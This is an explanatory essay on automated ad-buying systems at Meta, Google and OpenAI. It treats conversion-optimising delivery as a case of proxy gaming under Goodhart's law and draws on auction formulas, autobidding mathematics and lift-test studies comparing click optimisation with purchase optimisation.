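# Automated ad targeting as a case of proxy gaming: how conversion-optimising systems miss the advertiser's goal

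## What an advertiser hands over, and what it wants back

In automated ad targeting, a company buying online ads names an event it wants, such as a click, a sign-up or a purchase, and the platform's software chooses who sees the ad, where it appears and how much to bid for the space. This software, called the delivery system, predicts how people will respond to an ad, bids in auctions to show it, and learns from the results. Google and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) both sell advertising this way, and OpenAI began doing the same for ads in ChatGPT in 2026.

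An advertiser usually wants profit from customers it would not have had without the ads, and rarely wants clicks or sign-ups for their own sake. No delivery system can observe that profit directly, so the advertiser picks a measurable event as a proxy, and the system tries to produce as many of those events as the budget allows. It can produce more of them without increasing the profit. AI safety researchers worry about this arrangement in general, where an optimiser pursues a goal as someone has stated it and nobody outside can check how, and advertisers have dealt with a commercial version of it for years.

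### From impression to profit

Several steps lie between showing an ad and making money from it, and each is harder to count than the one before. The table shows these steps for an invented campaign that costs $1,000 and sells a $100 product. The shop keeps $60 from each sale before paying for ads.

| Step | Invented figure | Who can record it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impression (the ad appears on a screen) | 100,000 | The platform, at once |
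| Click | 1,000 | The platform, at once |
| Sign-up | 60 | The advertiser's website, which has to report it back |
| Purchase | 20 | The advertiser, sometimes days later or offline |
| Incremental purchase (one that would not have happened without the ad) | 8 | Nobody directly; someone has to estimate it |
| Profit from the ads | a loss of $520 | The advertiser's accountants, after costs and refunds |

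If all 20 sales are credited to the ads, the campaign made a profit. The sales brought in $2,000, for a return on ad spend (ROAS, the revenue a platform credits to ads divided by what the ads cost) of 2, and their $1,200 margin exceeded the $1,000 spent on ads. But if 12 of the buyers would have bought anyway, the ads added only 8 × $60 = $480 in margin, and the shop is $520 worse off than if it had not advertised.

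Impressions and clicks are easy for the platform to record because they happen on its own pages. A sign-up or a purchase usually happens on the advertiser's site, so the platform learns of it only if the advertiser reports it, either through a pixel (a snippet of code on the web page) or through a direct link between the two companies' servers. Someone then has to match the report to a person who saw the ad, which is harder if that person saw it on a phone and bought on a laptop a week later, or called and paid by card.

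Later events are also rarer, so the delivery system has fewer examples to learn from. OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns*, a help page for ChatGPT advertisers, recommends an event "with enough signal" and warns that very rare ones make performance harder to evaluate. Google's *Answering Your Top Questions About Performance Max* similarly advises businesses that want leads (people who leave contact details and may become customers) to favour events close to the final sale while keeping enough volume, and to include smaller "micro-conversions" at first. This advice is statistically sound, but it means that advertisers with little data start out on the weaker proxies.

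Incremental purchases are harder still, for a different reason. A customer whom the ad persuaded leaves the same record as one who was going to buy anyway. To tell them apart, the advertiser would need to know what each customer would have done without the ad, which nobody can observe. The advertiser can instead run a lift test, which withholds the ad from a random group and compares that group's purchases with everyone else's. The test estimates, with a margin of error, how many purchases the ad caused overall, but it can't identify which ones.

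Profit then depends on margins, refunds and repeat purchases, some of which the advertiser itself will not know for months.

### Attributed and incremental conversions

A conversion is the event that an advertiser asks the delivery system to produce and count. An attributed conversion is one the platform credits to an ad under its counting rules. An incremental conversion is one that would not have happened without the ad. The invented campaign had 20 attributed purchases but only 8 incremental ones. Attribution can also undercount. If an ad persuades someone who then pays cash in a shop, the platform may never attribute the sale.

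ChatGPT advertisers with a conversion goal can pay by the click or by the impression, and their choice affects which conversions the system optimises for. If they pay by the click, it optimises for conversions that follow a click, while paying by the impression covers a broader set that includes people who saw the ad, did not click, and came back later to buy. OpenAI tells advertisers that choosing clicks "will lower your conversions". That drop could include both lost sales and sales that still happen but are not counted under the narrower rule, and an advertiser cannot tell them apart from the conversion total alone.

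Proxy gaming means raising the proxy, intentionally or not, in ways that do not serve the true goal. Suppose the people most likely to buy a brand of running shoes this week have already decided to. Software that targets likely buyers will show them ads, and the purchase count will rise whether or not the ads changed anyone's mind.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. People usually shorten it to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which covers several distinct mechanisms. The law doesn't specify how much worse the measure gets. A proxy can become somewhat less accurate when a system optimises for it and still be worth using, so the size of the effect in advertising has to be measured.

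### What the advertiser supplies and what the system decides

Advantage+ is Meta's name for the settings and campaign types that pass these decisions to its delivery system. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Advantage+*, describes the division of labour: the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and the raw material for the ads, and the system decides who sees which version, on which surface and at what price. The precise condition appears in Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads*, a guide for developers. A campaign for sales, app installs or leads counts as Advantage+ only if all three of these settings are on:

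- **Budget.** The advertiser sets one budget for the whole campaign, with one of four bid strategies. Meta recommends "lowest cost without a cap". The alternatives let the advertiser state a cost cap, a bid cap or a minimum ROAS.
- **Audience.** The advertiser either opts in to automated targeting or leaves age, gender and customer lists loose enough to qualify by default.
- **Placements.** The campaign excludes nothing, so the ad can run anywhere on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, Threads and Meta's network of outside apps.

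If an advertiser turns off any one of them, the campaign loses its Advantage+ status. Advertisers can still describe the audience they want, but Rijo reports that the system treats this as a suggestion and that only location and minimum age are hard limits in practice.

Google's counterpart is Performance Max, a single campaign that can run across Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps, the Discover feed and Google's display network. According to Google's *About Performance Max campaigns*, the advertiser supplies a budget, the conversions it wants to measure, an optional target for cost per conversion or ROAS, some text, images and videos, and hints about likely customers. Google's AI then handles bidding, budget allocation, audiences, ad assembly and attribution. Because it handles attribution, Google both pursues the conversions and works out which ads get credit for them. With certain settings on,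 the system also writes headlines from the advertiser's website and sends people to a different page of the site from the one the advertiser chose.

Besides supplying inputs, advertisers using Performance Max can block particular search terms and brand names, give some conversions a higher value than others, and set the system to favour new customers. These controls change what the system optimises for or exclude some searches, but Google still chooses which person sees which ad.

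### Why advertisers delegated

Rijo traces Advantage+ to a loss of data. In April 2021 Apple released App Tracking Transparency, which makes iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The change removed most of the device identifiers Meta had used to follow people from an ad to a purchase. Meta had to estimate the missing links, which took more data than any single advertiser had, so the platform took over the work.

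Apple is probably not the whole explanation. The timing fits, since Meta announced the Advantage brand in March 2022 and its automated shopping campaigns that August, but the brand brought together automated products that Meta already had. Bidding that simply maximises clicks or conversions had also existed in search advertising for years, as Rijo notes in *ChatGPT Ads makes automated bidding the default in new ad groups* (2026).

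Automation also saves work, and the reported numbers tend to look good. When Meta launched the shopping campaigns, it cited 15 A/B tests in which they cut the cost per purchase by 12% against advertisers' usual campaigns. An A/B test compares two versions of a campaign without a group that sees neither, so the result shows that counted purchases became cheaper but not how many of them were incremental. Fifteen tests that the seller ran and published are also fairly thin evidence. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, gave a figure closer to the advertiser's true goal. She said an Indian clothing brand that had been setting up every campaign by hand saw a 13% "incremental lift in purchases" after it switched to Advantage+. She did not describe the test, and the figure comes from only one company.

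Advertisers have adopted automation quickly. In October 2025, Meta (2025) put the annual rate of spending through its fully automated ad tools at more than $60 billion. By July 2026, Li put it at over $75 billion. Meta's advertising revenue that quarter was $59.4 billion, or about $238 billion a year, so the automated tools accounted for roughly a third of it.

During 2026 Meta moved further towards fully automated campaigns. In June, Hale's *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (2026) reported that advertisers would need to provide only context and guidance. In October Meta added tools that let advertisers create a campaign by conversation and describe an audience in ordinary language, according to *Meta lança ferramentas e agentes de IA para anunciantes* (2026) in the Brazilian trade publication Meio & Mensagem. But under terms that took effect on 30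 October, advertisers alone are responsible for the changes Meta's AI makes to their ads, according to Rijo's *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (2026).

### The same path in ChatGPT, in eight months

OpenAI's advertising business went from manual prices to automated bidding within a year. When it opened its Ads Manager to all US businesses on 5 May 2026, advertisers had to set a price, and the company suggested a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. On 5 June it began rolling out campaigns that optimise for conversions, and in August it added an automated strategy called Maximize results, which it preselects for eligible new ad groups. OpenAI's *Maximize Results Bid Strategy* states that the strategy "prioritizes result volume" and does not guarantee any particular cost per click or conversion, or return on ad spend. Rijo points out that this is a bigger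 step in a new market than in an established one, because few advertisers know yet what a reasonable cost in ChatGPT is.

Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT Ads Bidding Options*, reported that from 9 November advertisers could set a target for their average cost per click or per conversion, and that maximum bids for click and conversion campaigns will retire on 1 January 2027. A maximum bid limits what the advertiser offers in every auction, whereas OpenAI's system may bid above a target cost per click in any given auction as long as it works towards that average overall.

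### What the advertiser can see

Advertisers often call these systems black boxes. Here the phrase means that the advertiser sees its own inputs and the totals that come out, but not the model or most of the individual decisions. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company's reports contain impressions, clicks, spend, average costs and conversions. Those totals do not show why one person saw the ad and another did not. Outside agencies can help with budgets, bids and artwork, but they do not choose who sees the ad, because OpenAI's own system "controls all delivery decisions", according to its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*. The platforms' engineers can presumably see much more than the advertiser can.

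Google gives advertisers a breakdown of clicks, conversions and cost by channel, but warns them not to read too much into it. Google explains that Performance Max optimises for the best return on the next dollar, so a channel with a poor average cost may still have offered the best available purchase at the time. This reasoning is correct, but it leaves the advertiser with little to check, because the report contains averages and the estimates for the next dollar stay inside the delivery system.

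*ChatGPT ads shift from clicks to conversions*, by the market research firm EMARKETER, reports that ChatGPT's early advertisers complained of having so little performance data that they struggled to tell whether the ads benefited their business. EMARKETER expects conversion-based bidding to help. It probably will, because a purchase is a better proxy than a click, but a fuller count of purchases still does not show how many the ads caused.

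Advertisers have noticed the gap. The questions that Google chose to answer about Performance Max include how to get good leads, not just many of them, and whether the product merely advertises to existing customers. The platforms, however, mostly report success in counted events. In October 2026 Meta announced that improvements to its ad ranking had produced 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook in the second quarter (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results*). Even if both figures are exactly right, they don't show whether advertisers also got 15.7% more of the customers they were paying for, a smaller increase, or none.

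## How the system decides who sees an ad

When someone scrolling through Instagram nears an ad slot, Meta's delivery system has a fraction of a second to fill it. The system narrows tens of millions of ads to a few thousand, predicts how likely the person is to respond to each, turns the advertisers' instructions into bids and holds an auction. It then records what the person does and learns from it. Other platforms work in broadly the same way, but Meta has described its steps in some detail.

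Suppose one of the ads comes from a company that sells online language courses and has asked Meta to find people who will sign up for a free trial.

### Narrowing millions of ads to a few thousand

According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), the system first gathers the ads whose audience settings include a given person. Automated targeting makes this pool larger, because a company that leaves its audience to the software excludes almost nobody.

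The next step, retrieval, has to shrink the pool quickly. When Meta (2024) introduced Andromeda, its current retrieval system, it said that retrieval handles about a thousand times as many ads as later stages. The most accurate prediction models are too slow and need too much computing power to run on all of them, and *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) gives the same reason for a less computationally intensive first pass at LinkedIn. Andromeda sorts ads into a layered index and searches only the most promising parts, so it doesn't score most ads individually. An ad that drops out here doesn't reach the auction, however much the advertiser would have paid.

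### Predicting the action

For each ad that remains, a larger model estimates the probability that this person will take the action the advertiser chose, called the estimated action rate. For the language company, that action is a trial sign-up. Meta's *Bidding overview*, a page for developers, explains that the advertiser's goal determines who gets the ad, so an ad meant to get app installs goes to people who are more likely to install the app. If the language company switched its goal from sign-ups to clicks and kept the same picture, text and audience settings, different people would probably see the ad.

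The model behind these predictions is very large. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) describes a system that learns from the content of ads and records of how people engage, and whose tasks include predicting clicks and conversions. Its inputs include a person's location and activity history, which can contain tens of thousands of entries. Instagram tells its users that the estimate may also use their activity outside Meta's apps.

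This step must also be fast. Meta (2026) reported that its newest ranking model has around a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) and responds in roughly 100 milliseconds. To save time, the model processes a person's history once and reuses the result for every candidate ad. After the model launched on Instagram in late 2025, conversions rose by 3% and the click rate by 5% among the users it covered.

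### The bid and the auction

Meta's auction multiplies each advertiser's bid by the estimated action rate and takes the quality of the ad into account. The ad with the highest total value appears. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, write the rule out as a sum:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality score}$$

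The quality score is also a prediction, based on signals such as how often people hide the ad and whether its language is sensational. Facebook's older guide to bidding (2017) has the same formula with a broader last term, "user value", which also covers what happens after the click and how often the person has already seen the ad.

In the invented auction below, the advertisers bid for different actions, and the quality scores are in pence so they can be added to the other amounts.

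| Ad and action | Bid per action | Estimated action rate | Bid × rate | Quality score | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language course, trial sign-up | £5 | 0.4% | 2.0p | 0.2p | 2.2p |
| Shoe shop, purchase | £40 | 0.04% | 1.6p | 0.4p | 2.0p |
| Mobile game, install | £1 | 1.5% | 1.5p | 0.1p | 1.6p |

The language course wins, although the shoe shop bid eight times as much. Multiplying the bid by the action rate gives the expected money per impression, so the system can compare a cheap, common action with an expensive, rare one. A prediction 10% too high therefore helps an ad exactly as much as a 10% higher bid. If the model had put the chance of a shoe purchase at 0.05% instead of 0.04%, the shoe shop would have won.

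Facebook's 2017 guide says that winners pay only for the value they displace from losing advertisers. On a simple reading, the language company needed a bid component of 1.8p to match the shoe shop's total of 2.0p, so it pays 1.8p. At a sign-up rate of 0.4%, that is £4.50 per expected sign-up.

Meta describes the bid as what the advertiser is willing to pay for the action. This fits a campaign with a bid cap, but in most automated campaigns the advertiser sets a budget and the platform chooses the bid. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta's machine learning controls all the terms in the formula, including the bid, and that Meta does not tell the advertiser what it bids or what it costs to reach each person.

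The same structure appears elsewhere in the industry. For a campaign aimed at clicks, LinkedIn ranks ads by the bid per click times the predicted click rate. Google ranks display ads on bids, campaign goals and a quality score, according to its *About the Display Network ad auction*. *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (2015) called it common practice to bid the price of an action times its predicted probability.

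### Learning from what happened

The person then sees the language ad and either signs up or doesn't. The system adds the outcome to its training data, and Instagram says the predictions improve as more people view an ad, give feedback on it or click through to buy. Meta plans to shorten this loop by updating the ranking model's parameters almost instantly.

The system counts a trial sign-up as a success whether the person never opens a lesson or later pays for three years of Spanish. The model can't learn to tell the two apart unless the company sends back more information.

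The system's data is also lopsided, because it includes responses only from people who saw the ad. If the model wrongly rates some group as unlikely to sign up, it will rarely show them the ad and so collect little evidence of its mistake. The usual answer is exploration, which means showing an ad to some people whose response is uncertain to learn how they respond. Facebook's guide warns advertisers that narrow targeting and low bid caps leave the system fewer options to explore.

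### Getting the most conversions for a budget

A campaign takes part in a great many of these auctions and can't afford to win them all. Choosing which ones to win is the autobidding problem. Deng, Golrezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-channel Autobidding with Budget and ROI Constraints*, state it for an advertiser with several platforms, a budget and a minimum return. With a single platform and only a budget $B$, it becomes:

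$$\max \sum_n v_n x_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_n d_n x_n \le B, \quad 0 \le x_n \le 1$$

Here $v_n$ is the number of conversions the system expects from impression $n$. For a single impression this is just the estimated action rate. The price of winning the impression is $d_n$, and $x_n$ is 1 if the system buys it and 0 if not. (Fractions are allowed to keep the mathematics simple, and with millions of impressions they make no practical difference.)

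The best plan is to buy impressions in order of $v_n / d_n$, the expected conversions per pound, highest first, until the money runs out. If a plan includes spending on impression $i$ but leaves impression $j$ unbought, and $j$ offers more expected conversions per pound, then moving £1 from $i$ to $j$ loses $v_i/d_i$ expected conversions and gains the larger amount $v_j/d_j$, so the plan wasn't the best one. Only buying in this order leaves no such swap to make.

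The system doesn't need to know every price in advance to draw up this list. Let $\lambda$ be the value of $v_n/d_n$ at which the budget runs out. The system should buy an impression if $v_n/d_n$ is at least $\lambda$, which means the price $d_n$ is at most $v_n/\lambda$. In an auction where the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up, it can bid $v_n/\lambda$ every time. It will then win the impressions that meet this condition and lose the rest.

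That bid has the same form as the first part of Meta's rule. The most the system will pay for one expected conversion is $1/\lambda$, and multiplying this by the estimated action rate gives $v_n/\lambda$. So if the system uses one bid per conversion throughout a campaign, the auction selects the cheapest conversions. The quality score doesn't change this result, because a better score lets an ad win with a lower bid, which amounts to a lower price $d_n$.

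The right $\lambda$ depends on auctions that haven't happened yet, so the system has to adjust it during the campaign, which is called pacing. In an example from Facebook's guide, an advertiser sets a bid cap of $10, and the system may bid less so that the budget lasts for the whole campaign and buys more results at better prices. *PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that advertising platforms typically update such bidding parameters at fairly long intervals, such as every 30 minutes, rather than after each impression, which leaves enough computing time for elaborate methods of setting them. Its version of the problem also includes limits on the cost per action and constraints that protect the platform's own objectives, such as its revenue.

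Deng and colleagues note that advertisers generally can't enter particular auctions themselves and control only the budget and target return on each platform. They prove that an advertiser who adjusts only the targets can end up with arbitrarily fewer conversions than the maximum possible, whereas one who adjusts only the budgets can reach that maximum.

### When cheap conversions are worth less

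Let $w_n$ be what a conversion from impression $n$ is worth to the advertiser before it pays for the ad. The advertiser would like to maximise the sum of $w_n v_n x_n$ for the same budget. By the same swapping argument, it should buy in order of

$$\frac{w_n v_n}{d_n}$$

instead of $v_n/d_n$. It should also stop once a further pound of advertising brings in less than a pound of value, even if there is budget left.

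If every conversion is worth the same, the two orders are identical and nothing goes wrong with the choice of people. The orders can differ when conversions from one group are worth more than those from another. Suppose the language company's ad could reach two groups. People in group A like free trials. People in group B need a new language for work and cost more to reach.

| | Group A | Group B |
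| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per sign-up | £5 | £20 |
| Share of sign-ups who become customers | 2% | 20% |
| Sign-ups for £10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Customers for £10,000 | 40 | 100 |
| Cost per customer | £250 | £100 |

A system that maximises sign-ups picks group A. This brings in four times as many sign-ups as group B would have for the same spend, but only 40 customers instead of 100. If each customer is worth £150 before advertising costs, group A brings in £6,000 and the company loses £4,000. Group B would have brought in £15,000, for a profit of £5,000.

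The order flips because the groups' sign-ups differ more in value than in cost. A sign-up from group B costs four times as much, so group B is the better buy when its sign-ups are more than four times as likely to become customers, which here means a rate above 8%. A proxy can be quite inaccurate about individuals and still rank the groups correctly. If group B's true rate were 5%, for example, the £10,000 would buy only 25 customers from it, and the system's choice would have been right.

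The price of an impression depends on what other advertisers will pay for the same person. People who often buy things attract more bids, and people who click and sign up but rarely spend money may attract fewer. A system looking for the cheapest sign-ups will therefore tend to find some people whom other advertisers have judged to be poor customers. The strength of this effect varies by market and can't be determined from the auction rule alone.

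The example is also more extreme than a real campaign would be, because it assumes an unlimited supply of £5 sign-ups. According to Facebook's guide, costs rise as a campaign runs out of the cheapest results. If only 1,000 people in group A would sign up at that price, the system would spend £5,000 on them and the other £5,000 on group B. The company would get 1,250 sign-ups and 70 customers, which is fewer than the 100 customers it would get from group B alone but many more than the 40 from group A alone.

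More accurate predictions would not fix the problem. Meta judges changes to GEM partly by normalised entropy, which compares a model's prediction errors with those of a model that always predicts the average. A model with a perfect score for sign-ups would only predict more reliably that sign-ups from group A cost less. A cruder system that couldn't tell the two groups apart, and happened to spend half the budget on each, would have produced the same 70 customers as in the limited-supply case. A more accurate model can therefore leave this advertiser worse off, even though it would help an advertiser whose sign-ups were all equally valuable.

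Cost controls can also make things worse. A company that thinks £20 is too much for a sign-up might set a bid cap of £10, which would exclude group B.

Changing the quantity that the system maximises would help. Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* distinguishes between bidding for the number of conversions and bidding for their total value, and the second option effectively puts $w_n$ into the formula. The language company would have to report a sign-up from group A as worth £3 (2% of £150) and one from group B as worth £30. Group A would then return 60p per pound spent and group B £1.50, so the system would choose group B. But the company needs to know these values early enough for them to be useful.

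In October 2026 Meta compared setting up an ad campaign to briefing a person: "The optimization event is the ask. The budget is the constraint" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta says advertisers should let campaigns gather data*). The advice to be specific is good, but the analogy is imperfect. Someone the language company hired to find sign-ups would probably guess that it wanted paying students, and might mention that most of the new ones weren't paying. The autobidding formula contains sign-ups and prices, but nothing from which the system could infer that goal.

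### The learning period

A new campaign starts with no record of how people respond to its ads. Models trained on other campaigns help, but the system still has to learn who responds to this particular offer. Meta calls this the learning phase. According to *Facebook Learning Stage*, a help page from the advertising software company Marin Software, results during it are less stable and usually cost more. The phase typically ends after around 50 of the chosen events have occurred since the last significant change to the campaign, and Facebook recommends aiming for 50 within seven days.

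Google's *Duration of the learning period for campaigns and what affects it* gives a similar number, with the learning period lasting at most about 50 conversions or three conversion cycles. A cycle is the time from a click to the resulting conversion. Data from earlier campaigns can shorten the learning period. *Google rewrote its Google Ads conversion measurement doc* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that Google's help pages now also give a standard period of 7 to 14 days.

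The system does not change abruptly at the fiftieth event. Smartly, another advertising software company, describes the indicator that Meta shows advertisers as "largely cosmetic" and more of a rule of thumb. Simple statistics still suggest why the figure is closer to 50 than to 5. A count of $N$ independent events has a random error of about $\sqrt{N}$, or $1/\sqrt{N}$ as a share of the count, which is 45% for 5 events, 14% for 50 and 7% for 200.

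Fifty events also have to cover everyone who might see the ad. Suppose these people fall into ten equally responsive groups, so that each group should produce five events on average. By chance alone, any one group will produce two or fewer about one time in eight, and at least one of the ten probably will. A system that relied only on these counts would show the ad to that group less often, and would then gather less of the evidence that could correct its estimate. Groups that started well would get more impressions. Exploration and data from other campaigns limit this problem, but early luck can still affect how the budget is spent.

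Early results can also be accurate and still lead the system to favour the wrong group. Suppose the language company spends its first £1,000 equally on the two groups. Group A produces 100 sign-ups and group B produces 25, a gap far too large to be chance. At average rates, those sign-ups lead to 2 customers from group A and 5 from group B. With only seven customers, a split at least that uneven would occur about 45% of the time even if the groups were equally good. A system that optimises for sign-ups would therefore move money to group A before there were enough customers to show that group B is better.

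This is why the platforms want frequent events. Fifty sign-ups from group A cost £250, whereas 50 customers cost £5,000, even from group B. A small company optimising for customers might need twenty times the budget to reach 50 in a week. In its 2017 guide, Facebook told advertisers with fewer than 50 purchases a week to try a more common, earlier event, such as adding an item to the basket.

That advice can be right. With three purchases a week, the system would be acting mostly on noise, and a precise estimate of something close to the goal can easily be more useful than a very rough estimate of the goal. The advice works when the people whose basket additions cost the advertiser little are also reasonably likely to buy. It would fail for the language company, and the shortage of customer data that led the company to choose sign-ups would also make the failure hard to spot.

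The delay between a click and a conversion adds to the problem. Google's *About bid strategy learning in Search Ads 360* recommends waiting two or three conversion delays before judging a change. That takes a few days if people sign up on the day they click, but two or three months if they need a month to decide whether to pay. Smartly lists a new optimisation goal among the edits that make Meta's system relearn how an ad performs, and Fernandez reports that frequent manual changes to budgets, targets or goals restart Google's learning period.

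Meta's advice to let campaigns run before changing them is therefore statistically reasonable, but the language company could follow it and still lose its money. If the free trial lasts a month and the campaign spends its £10,000 in four weeks, the budget will be gone before the first trial users have to decide whether to pay.

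## Clicks as a stand-in for purchases

Even a small campaign gets plenty of clicks, so an advertiser with few purchases could optimise for clicks instead and lose very little if the people who clicked also bought. Two large studies, with data from 2011 and 2021, tested this, and their results conflict less than they seem to. The first found clicks useless for picking out buyers. The second found that optimising for clicks raised the cost of an incremental customer by about 31%.

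### Clickers and buyers in 2011

Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising* (2012), studied 58 campaigns run by m6d, a company that placed banner ads for airlines, banks, shoe brands and others. For each campaign, m6d showed ads to about 5,000 randomly chosen web browsers a day for one to five months. It kept those browsers out of its normal targeting, which produces lopsided data. The researchers recorded which browsers clicked on the ad, which visited the brand's website and which made a purchase within seven days.

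For each campaign, the researchers trained three models on the same inputs, such as the type of browser and its visits to 100 popular websites. One model predicted clicks, one predicted site visits and one predicted purchases. Each model then ranked browsers that were not in its training data, and the researchers checked how near the top the eventual buyers were.

One of their measures, AUC, is the probability that a model ranks a random buyer above a random non-buyer, so guessing scores 0.5. The click-trained models had a mean AUC of 0.49 and a median of 0.51, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The purchase-trained models averaged 0.53, and the models trained on site visits did significantly better than that. The other measure, lift, compares the number of buyers in the top-ranked fifth with the number in a random fifth:

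| Model trained on | Average lift | Share of buyers in the top fifth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks | 0.91 | 18% |
| Purchases | 1.21 | 24% |
| Site visits | 1.61 | 32% |

Site visits probably beat purchases here because they are much more common, so the models had more examples to learn from.

Many of the individual scores are very noisy. In almost half of the campaigns, fewer than one impression in a million led to a purchase, and even the purchase-trained models were only slightly better than chance on average. The most convincing evidence comes from the few campaigns with well over 100 purchases, where the purchase-trained models scored around 0.6 and the click-trained models stayed close to 0.5. In 42 of the 58 campaigns, nobody who clicked went on to buy, but clicks and purchases were both so rare that this could have happened by chance, as Dalessandro and colleagues acknowledge.

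The study also lacked a control group that saw no ads, so it measured who bought after seeing an ad, whether or not the ad caused the purchase. Someone who clicks out of curiosity and is then persuaded could be worth more to the advertiser than someone who was about to buy anyway. Dalessandro and colleagues argue that their conclusion also holds for purchases caused by ads, but they support this mainly with reasoning and less rigorous experiments that the paper doesn't report in detail.

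### The same campaigns, aimed at clicks and at purchases

A better test would run each campaign both ways, optimising for clicks and for purchases, and count the extra customers from each. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, did this during one week in autumn 2021 for 70,909 live Facebook and Instagram campaigns that were already optimising for purchases.

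The researchers ran two lift tests on each campaign, each using a separate 5% of the audience and 5% of the budget. The delivery system kept optimising for purchases in one test and optimised for clicks in the other. In each test, a random tenth of the people could not see the campaign's ads. If one of those ads won the auction for such a person, Meta showed the runner-up instead.

Most of these tests were very small. In the median campaign, the purchase slice had seven buyers among the people who could see the ads and none among those who couldn't. Many of the raw estimates were negative, which would mean that the ads drove customers away. Wernerfelt and colleagues therefore pooled the tests with an empirical Bayes method, which infers the spread of true effects from the noisy estimates. The pooled result is much more informative about advertisers as a group than about any one of them.

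| | Aimed at purchases | Aimed at clicks | Increase in cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incremental customers per $1,000 | 26.2 | 20.0 | |
| Cost per incremental customer | $38.16 | $49.93 | 31% |
| The same, for advertisers with lower past spending | $12.37 | $15.82 | 28% |
| The same, for advertisers with higher past spending | $74.06 | $103.03 | 39% |
| The same, counting customers in one week six months later | $112.69 | $154.77 | 37% |

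The figures for clicks are the median for purchases minus the median loss (6.2 customers per $1,000 in the main result), so $49.93 is not quite the median cost in the click slices. In the main result, an advertiser with the median weekly budget of $1,259 would gain 25 incremental customers a week by optimising for clicks, instead of 33 by optimising for purchases.

When they switch to clicks, smaller advertisers gain 17.6 fewer customers per $1,000, and larger ones gain 3.8 fewer. The paper emphasises this greater loss for smaller advertisers, but their ads were far more effective to begin with, and larger advertisers lost more in percentage terms.

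The researchers found no sign in the six-month figures that clicks bring in fewer but more loyal customers, which would have been a possible defence of clicks. However, they could look at only one week of purchases, and the ads people saw in the months between may have affected the result.

About 10% of the campaigns would have done better if they had been optimised for clicks. Wernerfelt and colleagues suggest that purchase optimisation was finding people who already intended to buy, while click optimisation reached a wider group.

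### How far to trust the 31%

The click slices used a simpler prediction model than Meta's real click optimisation. In a separate test, the simpler model's cost per purchase was 10% higher. This could explain part of the gap, but the researchers report that their main figure was similar after they adjusted for it.

The choice of campaigns may matter more. The main sample contains only campaigns that seemed on course for Meta's recommended 50 purchases a week, which meant three or more purchases in the purchase slice. This filter probably makes purchase optimisation look better than it is, because it selects campaigns whose purchase slice happened to do well but doesn't do the same for the click slice. Without the filter, the sample grows to 150,757 campaigns and the increase in cost falls to 24%. Some of that fall may be genuine, since a system gains less from optimising for purchases when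 it has few of them to learn from.

Meta could not record purchases in physical shops or by people who had opted out of tracking. The missing purchases make all the ads look less effective than they were, but they change the percentage only if one slice is missing a larger share of its purchases than the other. The experiment also shows only what happens when one advertiser switches to clicks. If every advertiser switched, auction prices would change too.

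Wernerfelt and colleagues published the study in *Marketing Science* in 2025. Two of the four authors worked for Meta at the time, and one of them owned its stock. Meta could review the paper for confidential information but could not block it over its findings. The company had an interest in the answer because Apple had just restricted the tracking data that purchase optimisation depends on. An earlier draft, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data* (2022), reported a 37% increase, from $43.88 to $60.19. The figure varies enough with the sample and the analysis that an increase of between 20% and 40% seems a fair reading.

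Even so, the effect on profit can be much larger. Suppose the shop from the invented campaign at the start keeps $60 from each sale before paying for ads, and each incremental customer buys once. At the study's medians, $1,000 of purchase-optimised ads brings in $1,572, for a profit of $572. The same spending on click-optimised ads brings in $1,200, for a profit of $200. The shop gets 24% fewer extra customers and makes 65% less profit. If it kept only $45 per sale, optimising for clicks would turn a profit into a loss. But click-optimised ads still bring in 20 customers per $1,000 that the shop would not otherwise have had.

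### Why the earlier result looks so much worse

Dalessandro and colleagues compared click-trained models with picking people at random, and found no improvement. Wernerfelt and colleagues compared click optimisation with purchase optimisation, but had no group that Meta chose at random. Meta's click optimisation might therefore also have been no better than random delivery, even if the ads persuaded some of the people who saw them.

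The gaps in the two studies are similar when expressed in the same terms. In the 2011 data, the top fifth picked by the purchase-trained models contained 33% more buyers than the top fifth picked by the click-trained ones (a lift of 1.21 against 0.91). On Meta, purchase optimisation produced 31% more incremental customers per dollar than click optimisation. The close match is partly luck, because the studies count different things and the first gap ranges from 19% to 56% depending on which inputs the models used. Still, optimising for clicks could do about the same amount of damage in both cases, even though one result is described as "no better than chance" and the other as "31% more expensive".

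The Meta experiment could also understate the cost for some advertisers. It lasted a week and used ads from campaigns meant to sell something. An advertiser that has judged its campaigns by clicks for years will probably also have chosen the pictures and headlines that get the most clicks. Dalessandro and colleagues suspect that this habit explains much of their results, since some banners of the time used flashy designs or promised prizes to attract clicks.

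### Who clicks

Some clicks are much less likely than others to lead to a sale, partly because a small group of people has historically done most of the clicking.

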